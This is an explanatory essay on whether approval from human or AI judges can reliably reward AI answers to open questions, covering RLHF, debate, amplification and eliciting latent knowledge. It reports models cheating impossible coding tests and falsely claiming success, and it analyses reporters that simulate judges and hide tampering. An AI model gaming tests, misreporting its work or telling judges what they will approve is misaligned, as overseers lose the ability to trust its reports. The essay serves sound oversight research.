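# Whether human approval can serve as a reliable target for AI answers to open questions

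## Approval, correctness and open questions

Developers train AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on approval. Approval here means a judge's verdict that an answer is good, when that verdict is used as a score or a training reward. The judge, who may be a person or another AI model standing in for people, reads an answer and rates how good it is. Training then adjusts the model to produce more answers like those rated highly.

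For many questions, somebody can check a human judge's verdict against the ground truth, the correct answer as known independently of the judge. An open question is one whose correct answer nobody yet knows, or on which informed people still disagree. A developer who trains an AI on human approval of its answers to open questions has to trust that approval without this check, and researchers disagree about how reliable it is.

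### How approval becomes a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this version as the canonical recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing sample answers for its GPT-3 model to imitate. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

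A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, $r$. Training fits the numbers so that the probability of a contractor preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores predict a 50% chance that the contractor will pick answer A. The predicted chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. In the last step, the AI answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers without any contractor reading them, and an algorithm adjusts the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely.

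The formula has no term for truth, and the data record only which answer somebody picked, so correctness counts to the extent that the contractors noticed it and cared about it. Their instructions mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Lambert points out that the chosen answer often isn't correct in any absolute sense; it was preferred to the alternatives shown, which may all have been wrong. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats human choices as partial, noisy observations of a hidden scale of what people want.

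InstructGPT was more accurate than GPT-3 on some tasks with checkable answers. When an answer had to use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This comparison can't show how much approval contributed, because InstructGPT was also trained to imitate the contractors' sample answers and GPT-3 was not.

### AI models as judges

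Human comparisons are expensive, so developers now often have an AI model make them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model a prompt, two answers and a principle from a short written list, and asked it which answer was better by that principle. They then trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on those choices, and the rest of the training ran as in RLHF. People still made the comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they supplied only about ten principles instead of the usual tens of thousands of comparisons.

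An AI judge can also assign the reward directly, with no reward model in between, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes. It often uses a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the judge marks each criterion pass or fail, and the reward is the fraction of passes, so an answer that meets seven of ten criteria earns 0.7.

Lambert prints a rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, and another requires that the answer convey a sense of intrigue and mystery. Anyone can check the number, but someone still has to judge the intrigue, so a rubric divides approval into smaller approvals without eliminating it. Lambert also reproduces instructions for an AI that writes such rubrics for science questions. The instructions give the AI a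 reference answer, the ideal response to the question, which nobody can supply for an open question.

AI judges often score an answer just by reading it, according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which proposes a judge that uses tools. Tools should help when the relevant facts are available, but they can't retrieve an answer that doesn't exist yet.

Some training doesn't need approval. Besides human preferences and AI feedback, *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) lists rewards for tasks that a program can check. In mathematics, the program can compare a final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run tests on the code. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the usefulness of this method depends on a verifiable ground truth. Where there is none, developers fall back on approval.

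### Four sorts of open question

Open questions differ in what could settle them, and that affects how long approval has to stand in for an answer.

A *proof question* is one that a checkable proof would settle. An example is P versus NP, the problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians or a proof-checking program can check a complete proof line by line. Until there is one, a judge can only say whether an approach looks promising, which is a much less reliable judgment.

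An *outcome question* is one that a future experiment or event will settle, such as whether a new drug will do better than the existing treatment in a trial whose results are not yet available. Because the AI answers before the result is known, a developer can either wait for the result before rewarding the answer or reward it immediately based on human approval.

Answering an *evidence question* requires weighing mixed evidence. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, gives the example of which causes a donor should support. The donor might ask, for instance, which health interventions improve lives most per dollar. The results can take ten years or more to appear, and somebody still has to interpret them. A single observation is unlikely to settle the question, because the answer depends on how much weight each study deserves.

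A *value question* concerns what is good or right, such as whether it is wrong to kill animals for food. People dispute whether such questions have correct answers. If they do, judges can be mistaken about them, as they can about a drug. If they don't, judges can't be mistaken in what they approve, though they may still contradict themselves or change their minds on reflection.

Practical questions often combine these. Stuhlmüller also asks whether a person should have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. The answer depends partly on evidence about the risk of complications and partly on how much the person minds wearing glasses.

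### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How well people can judge a result is separate from what could settle the question. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Fuzzy tasks have no such criteria. For example, reasonable experts may disagree about what a research paper implies.

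Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is also a fuzzy task, because people can judge the answer easily but would struggle to write down exactly what makes it right. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group, since people can give a reliable training signal on prose without a formula for good prose. Fuzziness alone is therefore not an objection to approval. The objection applies to hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. On these tasks, they argue, approval need not indicate correctness. One of their examples is judging how much a laboratory test of an AI system reveals about what the system will do once people are using it.

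The two classifications divide tasks differently. Checking a finished proof is crisp, and scoring a forecast after the event usually is too. Judging an unfinished proof or a forecast in advance is fuzzy, and evidence questions are fuzzy at every stage. Whether a fuzzy task is also hard to supervise depends on who is judging, since a specialist may easily judge something that a layperson gets wrong.

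*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) recommends experiments on tasks that specialists can do and unaided non-specialists can't. The non-specialists work with a capable but unreliable AI, and the specialists mark the results only at the end. During the work the non-specialists, like anyone facing an open question, have "no straightforward way to be certain" that any of their decisions are correct.

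The resemblance is limited because someone in the experiment does have the answers. In a talk titled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, described two established ways to measure progress on such tasks. Researchers can observe an outcome, for instance by running a piece of code, or they can pay a better expert to judge the answer. Leike expects both methods to stop working, because at some point there will be no better expert to hire, and many questions have no good outcome to observe.

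### How judges go wrong

Judges can approve a wrong answer (a false approval) or reject a right one (a false rejection). In training, a false approval rewards a mistake and makes it more frequent, while a false rejection teaches the AI to avoid a right answer. False rejections deserve particular attention on open questions, where the right answer may look odd to judges who don't know it yet.

Whether judges err separately or together also matters. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time, and adding more judges would raise that figure. If all nine hold the same mistaken belief, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge. An error that judges share and repeat is called a systematic error, and adding more judges doesn't remove it.

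As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as the reverse. More data can average away noise but not bias. However, the rule covers preference data in general, and human bias may not be low on questions the judges cannot check.

Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for such a check. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Under the simplifying assumptions that every pair had a better answer and that the contractors erred independently, this is the agreement one would expect if they were right 84% of the time, but also if they were right only 16% of the time. People who are usually wrong about a two-way choice agree as often as people who are usually right, so distinguishing the two cases requires ground truth.

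### A sign and a target

Approval can be a good sign of correctness in answers that already exist and still make a bad target for training. Training an AI to get approval can make approval a less reliable sign of correctness.

Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and an AI is right half the time. Then 82% of approved answers are right, so approval is a fairly good guide to correctness. Training the AI to win approval could make it more accurate. If it becomes right 80% of the time and the judge's error rates stay the same, 95% of approved answers are right. But training could instead make the AI's wrong answers more convincing. If it is still right only half the time and the judge now approves 80% of its wrong answers, only 53% of approved answers are right. The convincing AI wins approval 85% of the time and the accurate one 76%, so a developer who looked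 only at approval would choose the convincing one.

Lambert connects this with Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Stuhlmüller reaches the same problem through incentives, imagining experts who care only about the score the asker will give them. These experts will be helpful exactly as far as helpfulness raises their score.

Two gaps are easy to confuse here. One is between the reward model and the people whose choices it predicts. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained an AI against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the AI's score from that model no longer raised its score from the other. The AI had begun to exploit quirks of one model that the other didn't share. Developers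 can narrow this gap by collecting new comparisons or by penalizing the AI for drifting too far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues included such a penalty in their training.

The remaining gap is between what judges approve and what is correct. Both reward models in the split experiment learned from human choices, so both would have learned any error common to those choices, and comparing the models could not have revealed it. More choices from the same judges wouldn't help. Debate and amplification are proposals to narrow the gap by giving judges AI help.

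When training raises a judge's approval of an AI's answers to an open question, does the share of correct answers also rise, or does the AI mainly get better at producing errors the judge will approve? The answer may differ between proof, outcome, evidence and value questions. For value questions, it depends first on whether "correct" means anything beyond what people would approve.

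## Arguments that approval and correctness come apart

Approval can mislead before anyone trains an AI on it, because right answers to hard questions are rare. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 10 of them right, and a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The judge approves 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so only a third of the approved answers are right. In the earlier example, the figure was 82% with the same judge because half of the AI's answers were right.

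In general, approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a fixed factor:

$$\text{odds after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of right answers approved}}{\text{share of wrong answers approved}}.$$

For this judge, the factor is 90/20, or 4.5. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a one-in-three chance.

Using more judges can help a great deal. If a developer accepts only answers that three such judges all approve, and the judges err independently, the factor applies three times. The developer then accepts about 7.3 right answers and 0.7 wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers are right, but nearly three of the ten right answers are rejected. If the judges share all their errors, however, they approve the same 27 answers as a single judge, and only a third of those are right.

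Real judges probably share some of their errors but not all. Suppose that 9 of the 18 wrong answers would fool any judge, and that the judges err independently on the rest. Then about 44% of the answers that all three approve are right. Adding a fourth judge would slightly lower that share, because every judge approves the nine shared errors and each new judge rejects a few more right answers.

Now suppose training teaches the AI to win approval for 90% of its wrong answers too. The judge approves 9 right answers and 81 wrong ones. Approval has risen from 27% to 90%, while the share of right answers is still 10%. The factor in the formula has fallen to 1, so approval no longer carries any information about correctness. An AI that got all 100 answers right would also win 90 approvals from this judge, so a developer who saw only the approval rate couldn't distinguish between the two AIs.

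### Why training could hide errors

Bowkis and colleagues argue that something like this could happen in AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The agents would help produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI is not secretly pursuing its own goal. The argument assumes that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, and requires only that developers train them on human judgment of tasks that are hard to supervise.

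An AI trained this way learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are those they miss. In the example, the judge rejects 72 of the 90 wrong answers and approves 18. Suppose training leads the AI to give only the kinds of answer that the judge approved, in the same proportions. About 33 of the next 100 answers are right, so accuracy has more than tripled. But the judge, who caught 80% of the errors in the first batch, catches none of the 67 in the second. More training on the same judge's verdicts can't improve accuracy, because the judge now approves every answer.

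Approval works better as a target in this version of the example than in the previous one, where accuracy never changed. Which version is more realistic depends on whether the AI can learn what correct answers have in common or only what approved answers have in common. In both versions, the judge becomes much worse at finding the remaining errors, even if nobody intends to deceive.

Human researchers also write to convince reviewers, and their published errors are also ones that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues claim that training optimizes AI research for human approval more heavily than a career optimizes human research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence about how a colleague works. They may know that she is mostly trying to get things right, and can rely on this when they can't check every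 step. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI.

Bowkis and colleagues give four more reasons why reviewers may find AI errors harder to catch than human ones.

AI errors may not resemble human errors. An agent might write a test for secret scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the AI being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it. The mistake is obvious once noticed, and a strange error could sometimes stand out more than a familiar one. Subtle errors are more worrying. Language models can recognise who wrote a text from slight clues, so a model might recognise a test from wording that no reviewer would think to check.

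AI errors may also be more correlated than human errors. Copies of one model share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data and any biases in the reward. If ten papers by such copies rest on the same mistaken assumption, a reader who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Debate and amplification would face the same problem when they combine partial answers.

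Reviewing more answers also means approving more wrong ones. At the error rates in the example, a judge who reviews 10,000 answers approves 1,800 wrong ones. The error rates might well rise, since a reviewer with more answers to check has less time for each. An error can spread if agents invent the measures used to score other agents' work, because a flaw in a measure affects everything optimized against it.

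Finally, some research done by AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow. These arguments might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that the AI extracted from more data than anyone could read. A judge couldn't find a mistake in such an argument by studying it, and would have to rely on other evidence, such as the AI's record on questions with known answers.

The evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite from existing models supports only part of this argument. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These models did sometimes pursue reward dishonestly when they could not succeed honestly. But the developers caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The claim that errors will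 become harder to catch as tasks become harder to check is a prediction. Experiments on judge hacking (exploiting a judge's errors to earn reward) can test it.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

The example does not specify whether the AI has information that the judge lacks. If it does, the judge could ask for that information, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why an AI trained on human verdicts might not answer honestly.

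"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that runs a high-tech vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any given series of actions. People judge from the predicted video whether the diamond seems safe, and the AI searches for actions they would approve on that basis. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. The video would look perfect, but the AI could hardly have predicted it without somehow representing the tampering. In this sense, the AI "knows" that the diamond is gone.

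The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the AI that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple situations in which people can be confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

- A *direct translator* takes the AI's own information about what is happening and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe, and gives that as the answer.

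In the simple situations people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. The training data therefore doesn't favour the honest reporter, the direct translator. The two differ only after tampering that people can't detect, when the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Human mistakes in the training data favour the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator doesn't. In the 100-answer example, an AI that always reported the truth would win approval 90% of the time. An AI that predicted the judge perfectly could win approval more often, as long as each question had some answer the judge would approve. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives another reason for concern. An AI whose work already requires it to predict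 people can reuse that ability to predict their verdicts, but it might have to develop a new ability to translate its own information into ordinary language.

Better training data would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, and using the operator's account as the correct answer. This penalizes a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who thinks of every trick a human operator might try, would avoid the penalty and still miss tampering based on physics that no human understands. The developers could have other AI systems teach people that physics, but the reporter could then simulate the better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the teaching would eventually fall behind, since training an AI to predict something may take far fewer resources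 than training one to explain it.

Other proposals change the reward instead of the data. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict or vary with the AI's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator's answers would vary less. But a simulator could also give varied answers, without being any more honest, by using the AI's internal state as a source of randomness to pick among the situations a person would consider possible.

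These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. The arguments therefore show that training on approval could produce a dishonest reporter, but not that it will. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones, because translating what the AI already represents may be the most natural way to answer. According to *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, many of the machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect this. Approval can't settle whether honesty will carry over, because honest and dishonest reporters behave identically wherever the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. To distinguish them, researchers would need ground truth that the judge doesn't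 have, or a way to read the AI's internal workings.

The vault differs from most open questions because whether the diamond is in the room is a plain fact that the AI's predictions already depend on. An AI might be in a similar position on some questions about outcomes, for example if it had found a pattern in medical data that no doctor had noticed. On many open questions, though, the AI doesn't know the answer either. An honest reporter would say so, while a human simulator would give whatever answer people find convincing.

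### When the right answer is that nobody knows

"Nobody knows" is often the most accurate reply to an open question, but many graders give it no credit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses tests that award one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. On such a test, an AI with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points per question by guessing and zero by admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

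Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing made-up facts. A comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how such scoring can mislead. On a test of short factual questions, the two models got these results:

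| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

By accuracy alone o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors and stating the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold $t$, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. An AI with probability $p$ of being right then expects

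$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9 points. With a penalty of 1, guessing on all 100 questions in the example scores 10 − 90 = −80, and admitting ignorance is clearly better.

That calculation assumes a grader who knows which answers are wrong. A judge without ground truth can penalize only the answers they reject. Before training, the judge in the example approves 27 answers and rejects 73, so guessing scores −46 and the penalty discourages it as intended. Once the AI has learned to win approval for 90% of its wrong answers, guessing scores 90 − 10 = 80, even though 90 of the answers are wrong. The penalty would have to be 9 points per rejected answer for guessing to break even. Penalties for error therefore suit proof questions that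 a checker can settle and outcome questions once the result is known, but for evidence and value questions they are only as reliable as the judge.

Even accurate penalties don't make an AI good at judging what it doesn't know. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the scoring rule into the prompts of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often when the threshold was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero on 4,326 factual questions, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

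It is less clear whether training on preferences penalizes honest doubt in practice. All the reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred a wrong answer stated directly to one stated with uncertainty. Their accuracy in picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer expressed uncertainty. The paper also describes a correction that greatly reduced this bias, so it may be fixable.

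Some evidence counts against these arguments. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, for reasons ranging from missing details to false premises. The models were best at abstaining, or declining to answer, when nobody knows the answer. In one family of models, abstention mostly improved during training on sample answers and human preferences, then got worse during training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. In separate comparisons, models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

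So a reward with perfect ground truth can also discourage models from admitting ignorance, if every training question has an answer. The good results on questions with unknown answers may overstate how well models recognise such questions, because it is easier to recognise a famous unsolved problem than to notice that a new question has no settled answer.

Human judges also need a way to abstain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when raters are unsure but must give a rating, their ratings may not reflect any preference. It recommends adding an option such as "cannot judge" and not penalizing raters who use it. On open questions, honest raters might choose it so often that the developer would have little to train on.

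A grader also should not reward every admission of ignorance. "Nobody knows" is a factual claim, and it becomes false when somebody solves the problem. If an AI got full marks for that answer on every hard question, the grading would give it no incentive to try to answer any of them.

### When checking is easier than producing

One reply to these arguments is that a judge can recognise a correct answer without being able to find it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. If checking is generally this much easier than solving, human approval could remain reliable even for an AI that solves problems no human could.

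Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's rate of producing errors is at least roughly twice its error rate when used as a checker. The checker counts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and its error rate is measured on an even mixture of valid and invalid answers. (The exact bound has correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match actual frequencies.) A model that rarely produces errors can therefore also recognise them, but a good checker need not be good at producing answers. The theorem only compares a model's answers with its own checking, so it doesn't show that a person can check what the model produces.

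The reply is strong for proof questions. If line-by-line checking cuts the judge's false approvals from 20% to 0.1%, then 99% of approved answers in the example are right. Training an AI against such a checker leaves it little to exploit, though someone still has to confirm that it proved the theorem people asked about. The reply applies only to finished proofs that someone checks. Bowkis and colleagues mention compelling but false AI proofs, which a judge who read only for plausibility might have approved.

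For questions about outcomes, a forecast is easy to check against the result, but judging it in advance may be about as hard as making it. People nevertheless have to decide whether to approve the forecast before the result is known.

A judge can only partly check answers to evidence questions. Suppose an AI reviews forty studies and recommends one health programme over another. A judge can confirm that the studies exist and that the arithmetic is correct. But to check whether the review gave each study the right weight, the judge has to read and weigh the studies, which is most of the work of writing the review. On value questions, a judge can look for contradictions and false factual claims in an argument, but can't check its basic moral premises in the same way.

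The accuracy a judge needs also depends on how rare right answers are. When 10% of answers are right and the judge approves 90% of those, the judge must approve fewer than 10% of the wrong ones for most approved answers to be right. When only 1% are right, that limit falls below 1%. Even if checking answers is easier than producing them, judges may still not be accurate enough to meet these limits. Researchers have to measure how much easier checking is on real open questions.

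### Normal science and conceptual research

Carlsmith's defence of human judgment is more specific. He also writes about AI systems that do alignment research, and sorts research by how people evaluate it.

In what he calls "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a clear numerical score, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. Normal science requires more judgment, because researchers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Conceptual research includes philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debate. People can think and argue about claims in these areas, but no experiment or formal proof shows who was right.

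Carlsmith considers the human record on normal science fairly strong, with clear progress and a lot of agreement among experts. He credits this to experimental feedback and formal methods such as mathematics. Fields that lack these seem weaker to him. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the working brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. He rates the record on conceptual research as "pretty weak" because disagreements there are widespread and persistent, but he thinks human reflection still provides some signal.

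His defence therefore helps mainly with proof questions, which have formal methods, and outcome questions, which have experiments. Value questions are conceptual in his sense. Evidence questions fall in between. A single trial of a health programme is normal science, but a donor who compares that programme with research on preventing pandemics must decide how to weigh very different kinds of evidence, which no experiment will settle.

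Normal science has a good record, but it also works differently from most AI training. Scientists reach agreement over years, after critics have repeated experiments and tried to refute one another. A judge who scores an AI's answer usually gives one verdict, long before any such testing. The scientific process could work well even if the judgments of individual scientists were quite unreliable. Carlsmith also acknowledges that the record concerns human researchers, whose colleagues had independent evidence about their honesty.

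Carlsmith has two further reasons for optimism. Companies that want AI to design products or find cures for cancer also need reliable evaluation, so there will be money for solving the problem. And if AI systems can safely do experimental research, people can use them to run many tests of methods for evaluating conceptual work. Such tests would still need a source of ground truth, which Carlsmith accepts is harder to find in philosophy or political debate. He also aims only to evaluate AI research at the level of the best human experts, which should be substantially easier than evaluating work far beyond it.

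### When iteration corrects errors

The remaining reply is that judges don't have to be right the first time. In the example, researchers who act on all 27 approved answers can discard the 18 that fail and keep the 9 that work, and a developer can use the results to correct the rewards. Approval is then used only to choose which answers to try, and a success rate of one in three may be excellent for that.

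Bowkis and colleagues agree that iteration has often corrected poor individual judgment in science, as when experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the luminiferous aether, the medium they thought carried light waves. They add that it works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. Iteration also requires that people can recover from their mistakes. If an overconfident safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous AI, the harm may come before anyone discovers the mistake. Trying all 27 answers is therefore sensible only if a failure does limited harm, such as wasting a week in the laboratory.

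Proof questions meet these conditions best, since a failed proof usually wastes only time. Outcome questions eventually produce feedback, but getting it isn't always safe. A small, carefully monitored trial can show that a promising drug doesn't work, but there may be no harmless way to test a forecast that an AI is safe to release. On evidence questions, feedback is slow and ambiguous, so an error can persist through many rounds. On value questions, people can't learn from observation that they approved the wrong answer. They can reconsider and sometimes change their views, but only with the same judgment that may have misled them before.

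## How debate and amplification are meant to work

A judge who reads a finished answer to an open question has to assess all of it at once. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, a second AI attacks the answer until the dispute narrows to a point small enough for the judge to settle. In amplification, people and AI systems split the question into easier ones and build an answer from the parts. Neither method supplies ground truth, so both can work only if the judge is right about the small points and those verdicts lead to the right answer to the large question.

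### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The paper gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. If a single AI answers "Alaska", the person has no easy way to know whether a better answer exists.

In a debate, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. If the question is where to go on vacation, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind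 again. By then the verdict depends on how long a passport takes, which the judge can look up.

The debate continues even after the judge feels sure. The judge might have been sure of Bali after Bob's first answer, having forgotten about passports, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's objection.

Two rules keep the debate short. An agent that changes its answer loses, so Alice can't escape Bob's reply by switching to Hawaii. An agent can also win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if it leaves the other points unanswered. A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would branch into beaches, temperatures and prices, with replies to every point, but the debate follows only one branch. That branch is evidence about the rest because each agent tries to choose the statements most likely to win. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate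 two professionals' moves can still guess which player is stronger from the score of one game.

The agents choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. After training, a developer can skip the debate and use an agent's opening answer, since training has favoured answers that hold up under the other agent's criticism. To reduce the amount of human judging needed, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and using it to decide most debates. As with other reward models, its verdicts can differ from those of the people it imitates.

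"AI safety via debate" bases its proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It tests the claim on pictures of handwritten digits, with a small image-recognition program as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest agent and a lying agent took turns revealing the pixels. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game. The judge had an advantage that a judge of spoken claims doesn't have, because the agents could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them.

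### Finding one bad step among 1,024

Debate can also expose an error in a long argument. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 173. Checking her claim directly would mean testing all 1,024 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the judge has time to test only one.

Alice first has to split her total between the two halves of the range. The true counts are 97 below 512 and 75 from 512 upwards, so at least one of her figures must be wrong. If she claims 97 and 76, Bob disputes the 76. Alice then splits the upper half, claiming 38 primes from 512 to 767, which is true, and 38 from 768 to 1,023, where there are 37. Bob disputes the second figure. Each round halves the disputed range, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 numbers to one. Alice might now be claiming that 1,001 is prime. Bob points out that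 it is 7 × 143, which the judge can check.

The judge has done ten additions and checked one number. An argument of about a million steps would take only twenty rounds. If Alice had given the true count and Bob had disputed it, she could have won by giving true figures in every round, whichever halves he chose.

This works because Bob knows which half to dispute. A judge who checked one number at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error.

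The same method applies to any argument with a definite halfway point. Alice states what the first half establishes, and Bob chooses which half to attack. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the last dispute is whether one line follows from three others that both agents accept. A judge who had never studied the subject might be able to check the logic of that line without understanding every term in it. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether people would do this reliably, or whether an agent could hide a flaw in a step that looks logical.

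### The theorem and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program to prove a general result about debate. The program must run in polynomial time, so its running time may grow like, say, the square or cube of the question's length, but may not double with every extra character.

Such a judge can answer some questions alone. If it can check an AI's solutions, it can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With debate, it can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

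The proof assumes optimal play, meaning each agent always finds its best statement, even if this takes unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the final point, and that the question is precise enough for a program to judge that point. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people are good enough judges.

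The assumptions fit some open questions better than others. On a proof question, debate could locate a mistake in a proposed proof, but if neither agent has a proof, there is no complete argument to halve. On outcome questions, Irving and colleagues note that agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. The result of an unfinished drug trial is similarly unavailable, so a debate could expose bad reasoning in a forecast but not settle whether the forecast is right. On value questions, Irving and colleagues leave open whether argument can move people away from moral views that were wrong to begin with.

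Debate can reward an honest admission of ignorance. Alice may answer that nobody knows, but she has to defend this, and Bob can win by showing that the question has an answer. A developer would notice if agents claimed ignorance about everything. It would be harder to notice if Alice gave an answer when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't show this.

### Splitting the question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification in 2018. It assumes that a person who can't answer a question can still say which smaller questions would help answer it.

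A person advising a donor on whether to fund mosquito nets or water treatment might split the decision into four questions: how many lives each programme saved per dollar in past trials, how strong those trials were, whether the results would hold in the region where the money will go, and how to compare deaths prevented with illness prevented. An AI answers the four questions, and the person combines its answers into a recommendation. Developers then train the AI to give that recommendation directly. The improved AI can help with harder questions, and the process repeats.

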